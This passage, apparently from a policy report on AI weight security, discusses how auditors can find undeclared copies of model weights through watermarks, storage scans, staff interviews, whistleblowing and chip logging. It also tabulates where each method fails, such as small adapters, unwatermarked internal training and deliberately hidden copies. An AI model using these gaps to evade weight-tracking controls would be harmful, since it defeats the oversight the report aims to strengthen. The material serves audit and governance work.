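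The test can fail after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the student models on general reasoning text without a watermark, detection fell to 1%, no better than chance. In the hardest setting, the test also failed when 10% or less of the training answers carried the watermark.

Watermarks are better suited to finding student models trained by outsiders than those trained by the developer itself. If a developer doesn't watermark the answers it generates for internal training, its undeclared students won't carry the pattern. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) instead trains reference models with and without the teacher's answers and checks which group the suspect model resembles. The two groups of reference models separated completely, but the study is an early one.

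### What staff know

IAEA inspectors also interview scientists and employees, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. An auditor could ask each research team separately where it has saved weights in the past year, which drives it has unplugged and which partners have received files. Departing staff are especially worth asking, because copies in their directories will soon have no owner.

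Interviews also help to estimate how many copies remain undiscovered. Suppose a scan finds 90 copies, interviews reveal 60, and 54 appear on both lists. The scan found 54 of the 60 copies that staff mentioned, or 90%, so it probably found about 90% of all copies, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 96, leaving about four copies on neither list. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same copies, as they would if someone had deliberately hidden them.

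Whistleblowers matter most when someone deliberately hides a copy. If each person who knows about a secret copy has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 18% with ten people and 87% with 100. One person can keep a secret copy, whereas a secret training run needs many people. Staff also need a way to report outside their chain of command, since their manager may have approved the copy. Whoever receives the report must be able to order a search.

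Tips can reveal what monitoring misses, as when an outsider alerted Anthropic to the contractors using Mythos Preview. Incident reports can also help if the developer records which copy was involved and whether it was on the register. If an intruder reached an unlisted copy, the register was incomplete.

### Which methods find which copies

The table assumes that a distilled model has its own weights, and that the auditor has the cooperation of the developer.

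| Method | Status | Checkpoint | Quantized | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Held by a partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage scan | Usable now | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small adapters are easy to miss | Yes | If the partner runs the scan |
| Reconciling computing time | Usable now | Only the training run behind it | No | Only after heavy training | Only after heavy training | If the partner shares its records |
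| Interviews and tips | Usable now | If someone knows of it | If someone knows of it | If someone knows of it | If someone knows of it | If the partner's staff take part |
| Descent test on weights | Usable now on a file already found | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | If the partner hands over the file |
| Descent test by queries | Usable now on a model that answers queries | Rarely, since few are in service | Usually | Usually | No | Usually |
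| Watermark test | Tested on small models | No | No | No | Often, if the training text carried the watermark | Only for distilled models |
| Replaying answers | Tested on open models | No | If it is in service | If it is in service | If it is in service | If the partner shares its logs |
| Keys for approved software only | Parts exist, but full coverage is only proposed | Makes it unreadable if encrypted from the start | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless someone tampers with the hardware |
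| Chip logging | Only proposed | While it is in a chip's memory | While it is running | While it is training or running | While it is training or running | If the partner's chips keep logs |
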